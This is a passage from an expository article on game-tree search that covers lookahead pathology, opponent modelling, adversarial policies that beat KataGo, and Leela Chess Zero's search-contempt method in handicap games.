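This happens because random scores favor the side with more moves to choose from. The largest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1 is *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, and the smallest is 1/(*n* + 1). In a two-ply search, a move that leaves the opponent four replies therefore scores about 0.20, and a move that leaves nineteen scores about 0.05. The program tends to restrict its opponent and, with a third ply, to keep many moves open for itself. Both are usually good ideas in chess, so the shape of the tree contains useful information that the evaluation function lacks.

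Board splitting contains no such information, because all positions at the same level have the same number of moves. A program with random evaluations would have to guess in this game until its search reached the end of the game.

### Pathological positions in real games

Pathology also occurs outside artificial games. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) combined simulations with experiments on two chess endgames, a modified version of kalah (a board game in which players move seeds around a ring of pits) and the 8-puzzle, a one-person sliding-tile puzzle. In all three games, looking further ahead made decisions worse in some situations, and the researchers concluded that pathology is more common than people had thought.

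In simulations, searching deeper harmed decisions most when each position had many moves, nearby positions had little in common, and the evaluation function could return only a few values. In chess, nearby positions are generally similar and evaluation functions can return many values, but this may not hold in parts of the game. A program that benefits from deeper search on average may therefore still make worse decisions in particular positions.

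Pathology causes more practical trouble in pathfinding, where a program looks for a route without an opponent. *Thinking Too Much* contrasts pathfinding with minimax, where researchers mostly had to explain why the pathology predicted by theory did not appear in practice. Luštrek found frequent but mild pathology on maps from commercial computer games. The program he tested searched *d* steps ahead and then took *d* steps before searching again, so it could correct its course more often when it searched less deeply. The program also learned from its searches, most effectively at small depths.

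### When sampling makes decisions worse

Monte Carlo tree search, which samples lines of play, has a form of this problem too. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024) studied it in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* using *critical win-loss games*, in which every position is a win for one of the players. If the player to move is losing, every move leaves that player losing. If the player to move is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, the *critical rate*. At γ = 0 every move from a winning position keeps the win, and at γ = 1 only one does. A program can generate the tree as it searches, so the games can be very large.

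To see how realistic this is, Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates in chess with the engine Stockfish 13. They sampled positions 10 and 36 plies into games whose moves were chosen at random, either from all legal moves or from Stockfish's top three. Each combination of depth and selection method gave about 20,000 positions. They then used deep searches to judge who was winning before and after every legal move. The estimated critical rate was above 0.9 in roughly 40% to 50% of the positions. At 36 plies, most positions had a rate either below 0.1 or above 0.9.

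These estimates probably exaggerate how often a single mistake loses a chess game. The method counts every position as a win for one side, although many chess positions are draws. A move that turns a tiny advantage into a tiny disadvantage therefore counts as throwing away a win.

High critical rates are a problem for sampling because they make good and bad moves look alike further down the tree. Take γ = 1 with two moves per position, and let Max choose between a winning move and a losing one. The share of positions won for Max is 100% immediately after the winning move and 0% immediately after the losing one. One ply later the shares are 100% and 50%, because half of Min's replies to the losing move are blunders. They are then 50% and 25%, followed by 75% and 62.5%, so the gap halves with every ply. With *b* moves per position, each ply multiplies the gap by 1 − γ(1 − 1/*b*), so it shrinks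 faster when there are more moves or the critical rate is higher.

UCT, the version they tested, averages the evaluations of all the positions it has sampled below a move. If it explores all moves about equally, most of the samples come from the deepest levels, where the gap has almost disappeared. This happens even if every evaluation is correct. Minimax would choose correctly at every depth from the same evaluations, so the problem comes entirely from the averaging.

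Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that with γ = 1 and a budget of *N* positions, UCT is pathological whenever its exploration constant *C* is at least

√(*N*³ / (2 ln *N*)).

For 10,000 positions the constant comes to about 233,000, compared with the usual √2. Nobody would choose such a value, so the theorem shows only that the effect can happen.

Their experiments are more relevant to practice, since pathology appeared at much lower constants. They generated 500 games of 50 plies for each setting, with two, five or eight moves per position according to their code, *mcts lp*. UCT sampled between 10 and 100,000 positions per decision. To imitate a real evaluation function, they drew at random from Stockfish's estimates for winning and losing chess positions. At γ = 1, more search led to worse decisions for every exploration constant, number of moves and evaluation function they tried. At γ = 0.9,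 the effect was clearest with many moves and a high exploration constant, and at γ = 0.5 it almost vanished. Coquelin and Munos had proposed more exploration to remedy UCT's slow convergence, but it does harm in these games.

Alpha-beta search was pathological in the same games, especially when γ was 0.7 or more. This partly conflicts with the 2010 study by Nau and colleagues, because the evaluation function had many possible values, which should have made pathology less likely. A likely reason is that the model draws each position's evaluation separately, so two neighbouring positions can receive very different scores for no reason. Real chess evaluations change more gradually. Nguyen and Ramanujan didn't test real games, and UCT showed few signs of pathology in Pearl's board-splitting games, which they could only run at small sizes. Nobody has yet shown that a sampling program should search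 less in chess positions with high critical rates.

### Combining values differently

Minimax keeps only the best value at each position, so a single overrated move can determine the result. *Product propagation*, which Pearl proposed, uses the values of all the moves and treats them as independent probabilities of winning. If two moves have winning chances of 0.6 and 0.5, minimax gives the position 0.6, while product propagation gives it 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, the chance that at least one of them wins.

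Nau found that product propagation removed the pathology in board splitting. With 12 plies left, its accuracy rose from 62.1% at depth 1 to 68.4% at depth 10, while minimax's fell to 51.7%. In incremental games, the two methods' accuracy never differed by more than 1.3%. But better decisions hardly led to more wins. In contests of 3,200 board-splitting games at each depth, product propagation won between 47.8% and 54.0% against minimax. It was much more accurate only at certain stages of a game, and a player who makes one good decision can still lose by making a bad one later.

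Many of those games had the same winner whichever method each player used. *An Evaluation of Two Alternatives to Minimax* (Nau, Purdom and Tzeng, 2013), another paper from the 1980s, therefore had each pair of methods play every board twice, swapping sides. It counted only the boards on which one method won both games. At depth 6, product propagation won 348 of 567 such boards against minimax. A compromise between the two, *average propagation*, won 385 of 525.

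They also explain why a compromise between minimax and product propagation might work best. Minimax is correct if the player will never revise the current estimates, and product propagation is correct if everyone plays perfectly after the next move. A real program falls between these two cases because it searches again on each turn and its estimates gradually improve.

The advantage doesn't carry over reliably to other games. In another family of board-splitting games, Nau and colleagues found that both alternatives did somewhat worse than minimax when all three methods used an evaluation function suited to the game. They also cite a master's thesis in which minimax clearly beat both in Othello, and preliminary results in which both beat minimax in a modified version of kalah. Product propagation's independence assumption is least accurate in games where nearby positions resemble each other,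 which are also the games where an alternative to minimax is least needed.

The alternatives to minimax also rule out alpha-beta pruning, because every value in the tree affects the result. In chess, a different rule would therefore have to improve play more than the extra depth that pruning allows. Nau and colleagues thought backgammon was more promising for these rules, since the dice already make deep searches impractical.

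In 2009, Brandon Wilson, Austin Parker and Dana Nau proposed *error-minimising minimax*, which keeps the minimax rule but tries to avoid using it where it does harm. It estimates how unreliable the values are and uses a shallower search where a deeper one would add more error than it removes. In the two-move tree, it would be better to keep a direct estimate with an error of 0.1 than to replace it with a backed-up value whose error is 0.19. This selective approach fits the finding that pathology affects only some positions. However, the method requires the program's error rates, which are hard to measure in most of chess. Researchers can measure them in endgames where complete tables give the true values, but elsewhere they can only compare one search with a deeper one, which might also be pathological.

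## Facing an opponent who sees further

A player should ask why the opponent made a move unless they have searched the whole game tree, in which case asking gains them nothing. A stronger opponent may have chosen the move for a reason that lies outside the part the player has searched.

### A queen that looks free

If the opponent leaves a queen where the player can capture it, and the player's search finds nothing wrong with the capture, then either the opponent has blundered or the capture loses for a reason the search did not reach. If this opponent makes sound sacrifices too deep for the player to see on 0.5% of moves, and blunders a queen on 1%, the chance of a trap is 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third. If a master makes such sacrifices equally often but blunders a queen on only 0.01% of moves, the chance is 0.5/0.51, or about 98%, even with the same board and search result.

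If capturing a blundered queen wins (+1), falling into a trap loses (−1) and declining leaves the game level (0), the player should capture when the chance of a trap is below one half. The player should therefore capture against the weaker opponent and decline against the master. The weaker opponent would probably find fewer deep sacrifices than the master does, so the real contrast would be larger than in this example.

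Further search reduces the need for this inference, but only a complete search would expose every trap. Suppose a longer search would expose 90% of the traps, and it finds none. The chance of a trap falls to about 5% against the first opponent but only to 83% against the master, so the player should still decline the master's queen.

The offer is also evidence about which opponent the player faces. If the player initially thinks the two equally likely, the chance of facing the weaker one rises to 75%, because the weaker opponent leaves a queen open to capture about three times as often as the stronger one. The chance of a trap is then almost exactly one half.

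### Valuing a position the opponent chose

Ngo's note proposes building this inference into the value of every position. The player would estimate how good a position is *given that the opponent chose to enter it*. That estimate may be lower than one based on the board alone.

He compares this with a model of stock markets that Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published in 1985. A dealer quotes an *ask* price, at which customers can buy a share, and a *bid* price, at which they can sell. Suppose the share is worth 0 or 100 with equal probability. One customer in five knows its value, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the share is worth 100, 60% of customers buy, and if it is worth 0, 40% do. A purchase therefore raises the expected value from 50 to 60, and a sale lowers it to 40. A dealer who quotes an ask of 60 and a bid of 40 breaks even, while one who quotes 50 for both loses money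 to the informed customers.

The chess player's problem is harder because what the player should infer from a move depends on what else the opponent could have played. In Ngo's example, a seemingly pointless queen sacrifice is very suspicious when the opponent had many good moves, but much less so when the opponent was losing anyway. The player ordinarily estimates a position's value by looking at the positions below it in the game tree, but to allow for the opponent's choice, the player must also value the moves the opponent rejected, both now and earlier in the game. Those values depend on further choices, so each one depends on values throughout the tree.

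Ngo thought it more promising to start from positions whose values barely depend on how the game reached them. For example, a player who sees a checkmate in one move can be fairly sure that the opponent has simply made mistakes. The player would then use these reliable values to improve estimates of other positions, but Ngo did not know how to do this.

One reply to the note suggested averaging the results the player could expect against each program the opponent might be running, weighted by how probable the moves so far make each program. This accounts for what the queen offer implies about the opponent, but it values each case as if the player knew which program it was facing. With that knowledge, the player would capture the queen only against the weaker of the two opponents, for an average result of about 0.25. But a player who doesn't know which opponent offered the queen must make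 the same choice against both, and can expect only about 0.005.

### Choosing the highest estimate

Estimates can mislead a player even without an opponent. Suppose three moves are all worth 0, and the player's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, and the highest of 30 would average about 2. A player who picks the move with the highest estimate will therefore usually be disappointed. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Their remedy is to move each estimate towards the typical value for such options before choosing, and to move unreliable estimates further.

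This remedy doesn't protect the player from a better-informed opponent. Suppose the opponent has three replies, and the player correctly judges that positions like the resulting ones are worth 0 on average. Their true values have a standard deviation of 1. If the opponent can't tell the three positions apart, the player gets 0 on average, but an opponent who can will choose the worst one for the player, which averages −0.85. The player's estimates are right for such positions in general but too high for the ones this opponent selects. Ngo's conditional value is meant to include that difference.

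### Predicting the result but not the moves

A player who cannot foresee a stronger opponent's moves can still predict who will win, for example by using Elo ratings, which are calculated from past results alone. Arbital calls this combination of unpredictable moves and a predictable outcome *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of portraying characters more intelligent than their author.

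A match in July 2026 shows how far such a prediction can differ from an evaluation of the board. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo, the strongest Go program, with a handicap of two extra stones in his favour. Because of the handicap, computer analysis gave him a 99% chance of winning at the start of the third game (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026), but this figure did not reflect the difference in strength between the players. Before the match, he had put his own chance of beating KataGo at about 10% (Chosun Online, *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」*, 2026).

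According to International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, Shin's estimated chance of winning the first game briefly exceeded 99% before he lost it. He won the other two. If his chance of winning each game had really been 10%, he would have had only about a 3% chance of winning at least two of the three, so his forecast was probably too pessimistic.

### What a rational player can gain from a limited one

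*Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2019) analyses the same contest from the stronger player's side. The limited player searches a fixed number of plies and chooses the move that leads to the best estimates. The rational player can reason about the whole game tree and knows the limited player's evaluation function.

Suppose the four numbers in the two-ply game (4 and 7 after Left, 3 and 9 after Right) are exact values of unfinished positions, and Min's evaluation function misjudges the 9 as a 2. Min will choose that position after Right. If Max knows this and can play the rest of the game perfectly, Max plays Right and gets 9, whereas minimax would play Left and guarantee 4.

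Kroer and Sandholm prove that this kind of exploitation can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the game tree when the limited player sees the whole position, searches one ply and breaks ties by a fixed rule. The rational player works out the limited player's move at every position, then finds its own best moves in what remains of the tree.

If the limited player searches two plies or more, finding the best strategy to announce in advance becomes NP-hard, which means no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. A two-ply player considers the rational player's next move, so the announced strategy changes the limited player's choices. The problem is also NP-hard if the limited player cannot see the whole position. These results cover games in which the players' interests only partly conflict, and they concern finding the best strategy, while an attacker may need only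 one that wins.

Exact values don't always protect a player with limited lookahead. In chess, a player who knew the minimax value of every position could keep the guaranteed result by searching one ply. Kroer and Sandholm tested the equivalent in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and one round of betting. They gave the limited player the exact value of every point in the tree when both sides play an equilibrium. A rational opponent could still exploit a one-ply search, although a two-ply search secured the value of the game. The values were calculated for equilibrium play, but the opponent could deviate from it after the point where the search stopped. Adding random errors to the values made the limited player lose more.

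Seeing further can also help when the players are not direct opponents. Mirrokni and colleagues study two firms that decide how much of the same product to make. If one firm foresees how the second will react, and the second looks only at the present, they can end up as leader and follower. In the standard textbook case, where the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing, equally short-sighted firms settle at a profit of 1/9 each, while a leader earns 1/8 and a follower earns 1/16.

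### A weak player that beats KataGo

An attacker can beat an opponent that generally sees further by exploiting something the opponent consistently misjudges. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. KataGo learned mainly by playing copies of itself, whereas the attacking program played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of those games. In its Monte Carlo tree search, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run this network on any position but could not inspect the weights. Training began against weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

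The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained another attacker against this protected version, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. It induced KataGo to build a ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack also worked without the protection against early passing:

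| KataGo's samples per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 samples, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million samples take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helped KataGo, but far too slowly to be a practical defence. The attacker gained nothing from using more than 600 samples per move, so its success did not come from searching deeply. The attacker also lost to human amateurs, who can beat KataGo only by using the same trick.

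The attacker's results give a lower bound on KataGo's *exploitability*, which is how much more than the minimax value a best-responding opponent can gain. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, the minimax value averages 0, because the value for one colour is the negative of the value for the other. At 4,096 samples, KataGo averaged about −0.95 against the attacker, where −1 is the worst possible score.

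Two other superhuman programs had the same weakness as KataGo. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but very high for a player that amateurs can beat. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone.

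### Attempts to close the gap

In December 2022, KataGo's developers added positions with such rings as starting points for a small share of its training games. The original attacker soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this defence and two others would also stop newly trained attackers.

For one of the other two, the researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and a new attacker then learned to beat KataGo. For the other, they replaced KataGo's *convolutional* network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, with a *transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. The new attackers still won often, as the table shows. The 27% comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

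| Defence | New attack | KataGo's samples per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Prepared positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
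| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but that recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. The network's input includes which moves this rule forbids, but the network misjudges the consequence. In *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, a discussion of the results, KataGo's developer reported that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the rule. He thought the network had learned to ignore the rule because it almost never affects the result in ordinary games. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects the misjudged rings.

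The developer explained the rings in a similar way. They differ in size, in what lies inside them and in how many free points surround them, and the number of combinations is enormous. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, and what it learns from other fights doesn't carry over well enough. Each attacker finds one or two of the resulting errors and gains little by looking for more. The transformer's failure supports this account, because it makes the convolutional network an unlikely cause and leaves self-play training as a plausible one.

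The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks. Training KataGo to resist a known attack took little computation, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

### Average strength and the worst case

A rating measures a player's average results against the opponents it usually meets, not the result it can guarantee. KataGo's failures show how far apart the two can be, even in a zero-sum game with fixed rules. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that nobody can exploit, but KataGo's training is finite, and the copy of itself it trains against rarely makes the odd moves that lead to a ring of stones.

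A failed attack is weak evidence about the worst case, because another attack may succeed. After the nine rounds of defensive training, one attacker won only 4% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 samples per move, but another won 42% against the same network at 65,536 samples per move. A guarantee would require a proof that covers every reply, and nobody has one for full-size Go.

KataGo's training site reported in September 2026 that training with new transformer models appeared fast and healthy. The attacks described here predate those models, so they don't show whether the new networks are vulnerable. The earlier transformer gives little reason to expect the architecture alone to solve the problem.

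In ordinary play, KataGo is still far stronger than any human. Shin spent months studying it before the 2026 match, and afterwards said he still was not confident he could consistently beat it with two extra stones. In the deciding game, he avoided complicated fighting and secured territory. Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, had beaten an earlier version after giving it nine stones.

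## Facing an opponent who makes mistakes

A player who expects mistakes can aim for the highest average score instead of the highest guaranteed one. In the two-ply game (4 or 7 after Left, 3 or 9 after Right), this means playing Right if the probability that Min chooses the wrong reply exceeds one third.

If Min replies at random, *q* is 1/2 and Right averages 0.5 more than Left. If Min never errs, Right yields 1 less than Left. A player who cannot tell which of these two opponents they face should therefore choose Right only if the random one is more than twice as likely as the perfect one.

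This threshold applies only if Min errs equally often after both moves. But the wrong reply gives Max an extra 3 after Left and 6 after Right, and people tend to notice large mistakes more easily than small ones. If Min's error rate is 0.4 after Left and 0.3 after Right, Left averages 5.2 and Right 4.8. Max therefore needs to know how often Min errs after each move, not just overall.

### Two kinds of optimal chess

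In an online discussion, the developer of a strong chess engine distinguished two possible meanings of optimal chess. A *minimax-optimal* player picks arbitrarily among the moves that don't worsen the theoretical result. An *expected-score-optimal* player knows how the opponent behaves, and maximises the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. It would make a losing move against Stockfish if it knew that Stockfish would miss the refutation.

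The developer guessed that these two players would be thousands of Elo points apart, judged by their results against Stockfish. Nobody can test this, since neither player exists, but some arithmetic shows how strong a claim it is. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, the minimax-optimal player scores at least half the points against Stockfish, so the other player would have to be thousands of points above Stockfish. At 2,000 points above, it would draw about one game in 50,000 and win the rest. That is believable only if the player can predict Stockfish almost perfectly, for instance because Stockfish always replies in the same way and the player can repeat one winning line.

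Elo ratings also suit this comparison poorly. A player tuned to beat Stockfish might do so far more often than the minimax-optimal player does, yet score below half against the minimax-optimal player. Elo gives each player a single number, which cannot represent both results.

Another participant suggested a compromise that requires no knowledge of the particular opponent. The player computes minimax for a changed game in which, with a small probability ε, a random legal move replaces the chosen one. Suppose that only the opponent's moves are replaced. In the two-ply game, a random reply is wrong half the time, so *q* is ε/2 and the player switches to Right only if ε exceeds 2/3. If ε is small enough, the player keeps the whole guarantee, and the random moves only break ties between moves of equal minimax value, favoring those after which more of the opponent's replies are mistakes. But real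 opponents don't err at random. A club player nearly always finds an obvious recapture, even if it is the only good move among 30.

### Putting the opponent into the search

*Non-Minimax Search Strategies for Use Against Fallible Opponents* (Reibman and Ballard, 1983) replaced the minimum at the opponent's positions with an average. *Searching with Opponent Models* (Donkers, 2003) describes the method as ranking the opponent's moves from best to worst and giving the move of rank *r* a probability proportional to (1 − *P*)ʳ⁻¹, where *P* represents the opponent's strength. At *P* = 1 the opponent always finds the best move, and as *P* approaches 0 the choice becomes random. With two replies, the wrong one has probability (1 − *P*)/(2 − *P*), so in the two-ply game the method switches from Left to Right when *P* falls below 1/2.

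Reibman and Ballard reported that in particular situations their strategies improved play at least as much as an extra ply of search would. An older method, which Slagle and Dixon tested in 1970 in kalah with two-ply searches, gives a bonus to positions that offer several good moves. According to Donkers, it beat minimax by an average of 0.21 stones per game, whereas an extra ply of search was worth 1.61 stones.

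Donkers found two flaws in the 1983 formula. It uses only the rank of a move, so it treats an obvious reply as no easier to find than a deeply hidden one. The ranking also relies on averages that already include the opponent's later mistakes, which means the imagined opponent foresees its own blunders but still makes them.

In 1993, two research groups, in Haifa and Maastricht, instead predicted the opponent's moves from its evaluation function. In Donkers' example, Max can secure 7 with one move. After the other move, Min has two replies, which Max values at 8 and 6. Minimax scores the second move at 6 and rejects it. But suppose Min's evaluation function gives the two replies 6 and 7 respectively. Min wants a low number, so it will choose the reply that Max values at 8. A search that uses this model therefore scores the second move at 8 and picks it. If the model is wrong and Min shares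 Max's evaluations, Max gets 6. Compared with the first move, the possible gain and loss are both 1, so the second move is better on average only if the prediction is right more than half the time.

*Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) develops this idea into a generalisation of minimax called M\*. The opponent model in M\* contains the opponent's evaluation function and the opponent's model of the player, which may contain another model, and so on. With no opponent model, M\* is ordinary minimax. The extra generality requires more computation, because alpha-beta pruning no longer works in every case. The search has to keep track of two or more evaluations, and a move that one player would reject may be the one the other expects.

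A variant of M\* allows the player's estimate of each of Min's evaluations to be off by up to ε. In Donkers' example, the 6 and the 7 remain distinct as long as ε is below 0.5, and Max can still count on the 8. Above 0.5 the two ranges overlap and Min might prefer either reply, so a cautious Max must allow for the 6 again and returns to the safe move. As ε grows without limit, the variant becomes minimax, whose guarantee requires no knowledge of how the opponent chooses.

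In checkers experiments, M\* outperformed minimax when its model of the opponent was correct. In Othello, according to Donkers, a program that knew its opponent's evaluation function exactly gained at most 4% over minimax, a difference not shown to be statistically significant. Carmel and Markovitch (1994) showed in *The M\* Algorithm* that an inaccurate model can make play worse. They also found that a program could learn an almost perfect model of a fixed opponent from a few examples. However, the program needed a list that included every feature the opponent used to evaluate positions, and no such list is available for human opponents.

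Donkers studied these methods in theory and in several games, and concluded that they were less useful than researchers had hoped. One reason is that a player with limited search doesn't know the true values either, so when the opponent's evaluation differs from the player's, the expected "mistake" may be a good move that the player has misjudged.

### Playing from a lost position

Opponent models help more in lost positions, where minimax gives every move the same value of −1, a loss. Peter Jansen studied this case in the early 1990s using the ending of king and rook against king and queen. The program had the rook and a complete table of results, and a person had the queen. In one of Jansen's methods, the program chose the move that left the opponent the smallest share of correct replies, which risked nothing because it only broke ties between moves of equal value. For example, if 2 of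 20 replies were correct after one move and 15 of 20 after another, the program played the first.

In *odds chess*, the stronger player starts without a knight, a rook or even the queen, and so is in a lost position from the first move. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that until 2023 even the best engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 at such odds. Leela Chess Zero volunteers then trained networks for odds games and let them play on Lichess. The engine developer had the impression that strong players who, with an extra queen, could easily beat Stockfish usually lost to Leela at the same odds, although Stockfish would beat this version of Leela in ordinary chess.

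Even with these networks, too much search made Leela play worse. At queen odds, its play improved up to about 800 positions (nodes) per move and then declined. The limit was about 10,000 nodes at rook odds and about 20,000 at knight odds. The limit rises as the handicap shrinks, which makes sense because a player with a smaller handicap depends less on the opponent's blunders.

To see why more search hurts, suppose Leela is evaluating a trap. The natural reply leaves Leela at +0.6, and a hard-to-find refutation leaves it at −1. After 40 visits, 30 to the natural reply and 10 to the refutation, the trap averages +0.2. Leela's Monte Carlo tree search gives more visits to replies that work well for the opponent, so after 1,000 visits it might have tried the refutation 950 times, and the average would be −0.92. Leela would then choose a quiet move worth −0.8, which loses slowly, even if its human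 opponent would never have found the refutation.

Here the estimates become more accurate as minimax values but less accurate as predictions of what this opponent will do. In lookahead pathology, by contrast, errors in the evaluations build up.

*Search-contempt*, Joshi's remedy, searches more deeply for one side only:

1. At its own positions, the program selects moves by the ordinary rule throughout.
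2. At the opponent's positions, it uses the same rule until it has visited the position a set number of times.
3. It then stores the share of visits that each reply has received.
4. On every later visit, it draws the opponent's reply at random in those proportions, however good or bad the replies turn out to be.

With a limit of 40 in the example, the program keeps assigning the natural reply a 75% probability. The trap keeps its score of about +0.2 while further search improves the program's own play after either reply. If the limit is infinite, search-contempt is ordinary search. The name comes from the *contempt factor*, an older setting that makes a chess program avoid draws against weak opponents and accept them against strong ones.

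Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Nodes per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

Ordinary search did hardly better at 20,000 nodes than at 100, while search-contempt kept improving. Joshi does not give the number of games or identify the opponent, so the table is better evidence for the pattern than for the exact figures. The change also raised the bots' online ratings against people by about 150 Elo points.

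A low limit also makes the bot play some poor moves. In April 2025, a player on a computer-chess forum complained that the queen-odds bot sometimes made one-move blunders. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, replied that the likely cause was the limit of 40 nodes for the opponent (Kaufman 2025, *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*). He explained that to win without a queen, the bot has to assume a rather low level of play from its opponent.

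### Results against strong players

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), also by Kaufman, describes the rules and results of a public challenge in March 2026 that tested one of these bots against titled players. The bot played White without its queen, and its opponent played without the queenside knight. The challenge offered $300 to the first titled player with a Lichess blitz rating above 2500 who won more games than they lost over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours.

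The players first had three minutes for the whole game, or slightly less time with one or two seconds added per move. The bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so Kaufman raised the limit to three minutes plus one second per move. International masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the longer limit.

Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, won the prize. He scored 20–14 after losing more than he won on his first day. The international master Felix Xie came closest with 25–32, and nobody else scored much above 30%. The bot's performance rating at the longer limit was about 2860 on Lichess's blitz scale and 2582 on FIDE's, and more than a hundred points higher at the faster limits. Kaufman also gives 2614 on FIDE's scale for slow chess, but that figure is based on the opponents' slow-chess ratings and doesn't mean the bot would play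 at that level in a slow game.

Xiong's score is also weaker evidence than it looks. If two evenly matched players play 34 decisive games, a given player will win 20 or more about one time in five. The prize went to whoever succeeded first, and players could try again after a bad day.

Leela Chess Zero reports that the bot often aimed for closed positions, in which the opponent could not see how to win without giving back material. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average, so even one extra second per move helped the opponent a great deal. Kaufman expected the bot's results to decline noticeably with each added minute. Its strength therefore depends on how little its opponents can compute in the time available, and a human player with an hour might be much harder to beat.

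Most of the online games against the odds bots took place outside any such challenge, and the players chose when to start and stop. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* collects results for the version that offers many handicaps. Its author, who tended to do better than the data predicted, suspected that these results overstate the bot's strength because people who win consistently stop playing or choose a harder handicap, while people who lose keep trying. Many also copy the bot's fast pace and play worse than usual. A commenter added that people resign early because the games are unrated and a rematch is always available. One user with more than a thousand games produced a spike in one of the graphs.

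Selection can also favour the human. Another commenter, with a blitz rating of about 2470, played about 70 games against the queen-odds bot and stopped on reaching a score above 50%. Anyone who plays long enough and stops only when ahead is likely to finish with a record that overstates their strength against the bot. The online games show that the bot often wins from positions that are almost certainly lost, but they give only a rough idea of how strong an opponent has to be to beat it.

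### What a wrong model costs

Stronger opponents can exploit a strategy tuned to weak ones. In the two-ply game, Min might err on purpose at first to persuade Max to play Right. Each deliberate mistake after Left gives Max an extra 3, and Min recovers only 1 each time Max later chooses Right. The deception therefore benefits Min only if Max is slow to notice that Min has stopped making mistakes, or if the later games have higher stakes.

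Search-contempt has the same weakness. In one of Joshi's self-play games, with a limit of 5 visits, White had a level position and a sound rook move, but the program pushed a pawn to the sixth rank. On a scale from −1 (a loss for White) to +1, the network rated the resulting position at 0.004, but its objective value was −0.82. One ply later, the network's rating had fallen to −0.34. Five visits were too few for the simulated opponent to find the refutation, but an opponent who looked further would have had a nearly won game.

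Joshi's other games, 100 per setting at 1,000 nodes per move, give some idea of how often this happens. When both sides used ordinary search and played their best moves, about one game was decisive for every twenty draws. With search-contempt and a limit of 5, there were roughly as many decisive games as draws, and with a limit of 1, there were more than two and a half times as many decisive games as draws. In the search-contempt games, both sides underestimated an equal opponent and so played objectively bad moves. Joshi thinks such games could be useful for training because they contain many positions that the network misjudges. Joshi also suggests that they might make networks less vulnerable to attacks like those on KataGo, but the paper doesn't test this.

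How far a player should speculate depends on the opponent's competence, as it does in the two-ply game. Haworth (2003), in *Reference Fallible Endgame Play*, analysed a rook-against-queen endgame position in which a king move shortens the defence by one move but sets the opponent harder problems. The king move was the better choice only against opponents below 2.5 on a scale where higher numbers mean greater competence.

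A player can limit the damage by deciding in advance how much of the guarantee to risk. Another of Jansen's methods considers only moves whose true value is within a fixed distance of the best. In the two-ply game, this allows Right only if the distance is at least 1. Jansen could enforce the limit because the endgame table gave the exact value of every move. In a full game of chess, the program has only estimates, so it may give up more than the limit allows.

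## Games with hidden information

In chess, the minimax value of a position depends only on the play that can follow it. In poker, the value of a hand also depends on what the opponent believes about it, which depends on how the player would have bet with other hands. An unbounded procedure for poker still exists, but it has to solve the whole game at once.

### Mixed strategies and the minimax theorem

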